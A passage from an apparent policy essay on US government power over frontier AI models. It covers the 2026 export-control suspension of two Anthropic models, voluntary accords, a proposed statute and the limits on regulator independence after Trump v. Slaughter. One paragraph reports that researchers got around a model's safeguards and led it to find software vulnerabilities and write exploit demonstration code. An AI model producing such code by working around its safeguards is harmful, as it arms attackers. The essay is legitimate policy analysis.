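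Even so, the order is closer to a request backed by a threat than to a licence requirement, which would forbid a release until officials approved it. A company that expects the government to carry out the threat may behave much as if it needed a licence, but without a published standard to meet, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal.

On 29 September, Trump signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promises would risk the president's displeasure rather than a fine, and he could punish one company for a breach he overlooked in another.

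### Why the government suspended Fable 5

For 18 days in June 2026, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, needed a government licence. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber security work.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

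The government has not published its reasons, so the available explanations come from Anthropic and from what officials said later. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code.

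Anthropic had an interest in calling the fault minor. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," not on a phone call. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear from S&P Global's account of the hearing whether CAISI assessed the models before Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic says CAISI researchers later tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

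Amazon's part in the case illustrates the problem of depending on industry. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also develops its own. Its researchers may have reported the fault for good reasons, but a government without its own findings would struggle to judge how much Amazon's business interests influenced them.

The legal authority for Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is easier to establish than the reason for it. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Anthropic letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national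 security, and on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specific exports.

Both are a poor fit for an order to stop people using a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The letter cut off nearly all foreigners on the same ground, including Canadians with no connection to military intelligence.

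It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, handing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees answers, not the model's weights or source code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay treats that argument as weak, since the bureau has said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

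The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which may have left the court with little to decide. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

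*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions. His letter cites commitments by Anthropic to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore faces conditions that no published rule imposes on its competitors.

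No public evidence shows that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department caused Lutnick's letter, though the suspension could be read as political punishment. The department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about powerful new models.

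### Would a statute make this power more accountable?

The June episode gives supporters of a regulator an argument that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. The government can already stop a model, they can argue, and it should do so under public rules. Lutnick did not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. A statute could set a standard for stopping a model, require the government to give reasons and grant the company a hearing.

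The reply is that a statute would give the same politicians more power. Lutnick's order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Legal doubt also restrains officials, because a secretary who relies on a strained reading of export law risks losing in court. The FRONTIER Act would remove that doubt by giving the Secretary of Commerce, the official who sent the June letter, express power to suspend a model for everybody.

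Applying the FRONTIER Act to the June case supports both sides. If Anthropic's account of the fault is right, the evidence would probably have fallen short of the imminent catastrophic risk that the Act requires. But a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have waited until 12 July to decide, 12 days after the real suspension ended. No court would have reviewed the order before then, except on a constitutional claim.

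The Act might not have applied to Lutnick's letter, because it limits only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk and the letter cited export law. Whether a statute would make the government more accountable therefore depends heavily on whether Congress also narrows the older powers. Congress could specify, for example, that letting someone use a model over the internet is not an export, or that officials may restrict such use only through the new procedure. Without a clause like that, officials could use whichever power suited them.

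### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has traditionally limited political control of regulators by creating independent agencies, whose leaders serve fixed terms and can be removed by the president only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely closed off that option in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. The Court held, six to three, that the statute's protection against removal was unconstitutional. The commission writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and the majority regarded these as executive powers that the president must control. The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies.

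A frontier AI regulator with broad rulemaking authority would do much the same things as the FTC, so the president could almost certainly fire its head at will. The independent body proposed in the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework would therefore lack the kind of independence its sponsors presumably intended. A fixed term would still limit how long an official could serve without reappointment, but it would not stop the president from firing the official sooner.

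Having board members from both parties wouldn't protect the regulator from political control. National Law Review notes that the FTC was designed for five commissioners from both parties but has only two, both from the president's party. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to separate regulating safety from promoting nuclear power, faces the same pressure. Trump fired one of its five members in June 2025.

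The Court left some questions open, including whether the Federal Reserve should be treated differently from other agencies. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court ruled the same day for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, but only because the administration had not let her argue her case. An AI regulator could not easily rely on the possible exception for the Federal Reserve, which is based on the Fed's resemblance to the early national banks.

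The rule does not cover an office with no executive power, which gives Congress a more promising option. The Court cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* that allows Congress to create bodies for investigation and information outside the president's control. Congress could therefore try to protect an institute that only tested models and published the results. It might place the institute in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot remove that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. Such an institute could not write rules or stop a model, and a power to demand models from companies might need careful drafting. But it could tell the public when the regulator had ignored a serious danger or exaggerated a small one.

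Parliament has more freedom to protect officials from dismissal. The Treasury needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the leaders of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. An Act could protect AISI's director in the same way.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main target | What it might have changed in June 2026 | Main weakness |
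|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Political pressure | Nothing, since a cabinet secretary acted | The US president can remove most regulators early |
| Written findings | Capture and political misuse | Anthropic would have known what to fix | Officials can classify the evidence |
| Expiry dates | Political misuse | Nothing, if the limit exceeded 18 days | Officials can renew the order |
| Court review | Capture and political misuse | A judge could have ruled on the export theory | Cases are slow, and judges often defer on national security |
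| Conflict rules | Capture | Officials might have had to disclose their financial ties to developers | Strict rules shrink a small pool of experts |

Requiring officials to issue written findings would probably do the most good for the least burden. Anthropic spent part of June working out what the government objected to, and could have fixed the problem sooner with an explanation. If some evidence must stay secret, officials could publish a summary and show the rest to a judge and the relevant congressional committees. Findings would also help prevent capture, because a regulator that cleared a dangerous model would have to explain why.

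Expiry dates and court review work best together. A 45-day order can still ruin a product launch, and an order is effectively permanent if a court might not review it for two years. A statute could keep an emergency order in force but require a judge to hear the company within, say, 10 days. The judge would need to decide only whether the official had evidence for each finding the statute requires, not how dangerous the model was.

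Conflict-of-interest rules are the main protection against capture that doesn't depend on courts. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. A tester who left OpenAI with shares would have to sell them or stay out of OpenAI's cases. A longer ban on joining a developer would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it could discourage the people the regulator most needs. A sensible rule would apply the longest ban to officials who decide on orders and a shorter one to engineers who run tests.

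The June episode also suggests a rule of equal treatment. If officials restrict one model because of a fault, the statute could require them to check whether rival models share it, and to treat them alike or explain the difference. This would make favouritism harder to hide, whether it came from lobbying or a political grudge. Congress could also ban the use of safety powers to change a model's political content. In March the White House asked Congress to prevent the government from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan reasons.

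### How to tell who is in control

To allow a test for capture like the one suggested by the Civil Aeronautics Board's 79 refusals, a licensing agency should publish how many new developers apply, how many succeed and how long they each wait compared with an established company. Researchers could also compare draft rules with final ones and check whether the changes industry requested had any technical support. The EU's AI Office may provide the first useful record, because it already has power over both large American companies and smaller European ones.

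A blind comparison could test for political misuse of suspensions. An institute such as AISI could remove the names from reports of faults in several companies' models and ask experts which faults justified a suspension. If governments kept acting against companies they were quarrelling with but left alone faults elsewhere that the experts judged equally serious, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A handful of cases would not be enough, since officials sometimes know things that the reports omit.

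The most useful evidence about Fable 5 would be any assessment the government completed before 12 June, which congressional committees could demand. If it describes a danger that other models did not pose, the Commerce Department had a sound reason to act but followed a poor procedure. If no such assessment exists, the department relied on another company's report to withdraw a product from everyone who used it.
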